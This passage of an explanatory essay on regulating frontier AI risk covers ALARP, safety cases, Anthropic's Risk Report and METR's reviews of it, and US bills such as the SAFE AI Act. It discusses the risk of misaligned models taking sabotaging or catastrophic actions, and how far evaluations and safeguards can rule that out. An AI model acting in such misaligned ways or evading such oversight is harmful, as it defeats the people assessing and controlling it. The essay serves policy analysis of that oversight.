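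ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, works only when the harm is finite. If the harm were infinite, no safety measure could cost too much, and the developer would have to keep spending forever. Even with a finite harm, the rule can be very demanding. At $10 million per life, halving a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people is worth $500 billion. The developer would have to adopt any measure that achieved this unless it cost grossly more than that, so most complaints about expense would fail.

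The weak point of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is that somebody has to know how much a measure reduces the risk. Where engineers can't calculate this, they can fall back on established good practice, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no settled standards from which to derive safety requirements. ALARP doesn't remove numerical limits either. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, some risks are intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce them, so a regulator still has to decide at what level a risk becomes intolerable and whether a particular model reaches that level.

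Companies usually present such reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. They argue that developers too often call a model safe because tests at the end of development found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. A proper safety case would start before training and continue until the developer retired the model. Whoever is responsible for the risk would have to record the risks that remained and decide whether to accept them.

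A written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, whereas a bare failure rate of 10^-14 gives them very little. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown dangers and may create a false sense of safety. The company responsible for a refinery's risks can be made to pay for most accidents, but no AI company could compensate the world for a pandemic, so it seems wrong to let the developer alone decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

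Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. It divides the argument about misalignment into claims, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and lists its limitations. One claim is that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

Words like these can hide whether a budget is met. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%, leaving a 40% chance of misalignment, and that misalignment always leads to catastrophe if nothing mitigates it. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4%, within the running example's budget of 0.01, or 1%. If it means 5%, the chance is 2%, double the budget. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lets companies describe a risk with labels such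 as "moderate" or "unlikely", although it also asks for a safety margin.

### Relying on limited capabilities

In late 2026 the most persuasive argument for the safety of leading models was that they were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed one section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, more than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based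 only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

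Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

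Anthropic claimed in its February report that the risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

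The public can't check much of this. METR's reviewers disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a reasonable motive, since the information could speed up the race, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

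### Bills in the US Congress

Several American politicians want to take the decision away from the companies. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and that Senator John Kennedy would soon propose a kill switch. Senators expected neither proposal to make progress.

By early December there were three more detailed proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

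| Proposal | Who would test models | Main powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards, before internal use as well as release |

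Hashim and colleagues don't mention a maximum failure rate in any of the three. A licensing system can work without one, but officials will still need a basis for refusing a licence. If they asked for proof of a failure rate of 10^-14 per query, they would have to refuse every general model. If they asked only for a good safety case, the outcome would depend on how much doubt they would tolerate. A published budget would at least let the public see how much that was.

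The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. That power fits the evidence better than a failure rate does. If models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, regulators can preserve that protection by slowing that growth until developers have a better argument for safety.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, a model answering a trillion queries a year would answer 1.5 trillion, more than the lifetime exposure in the running example.
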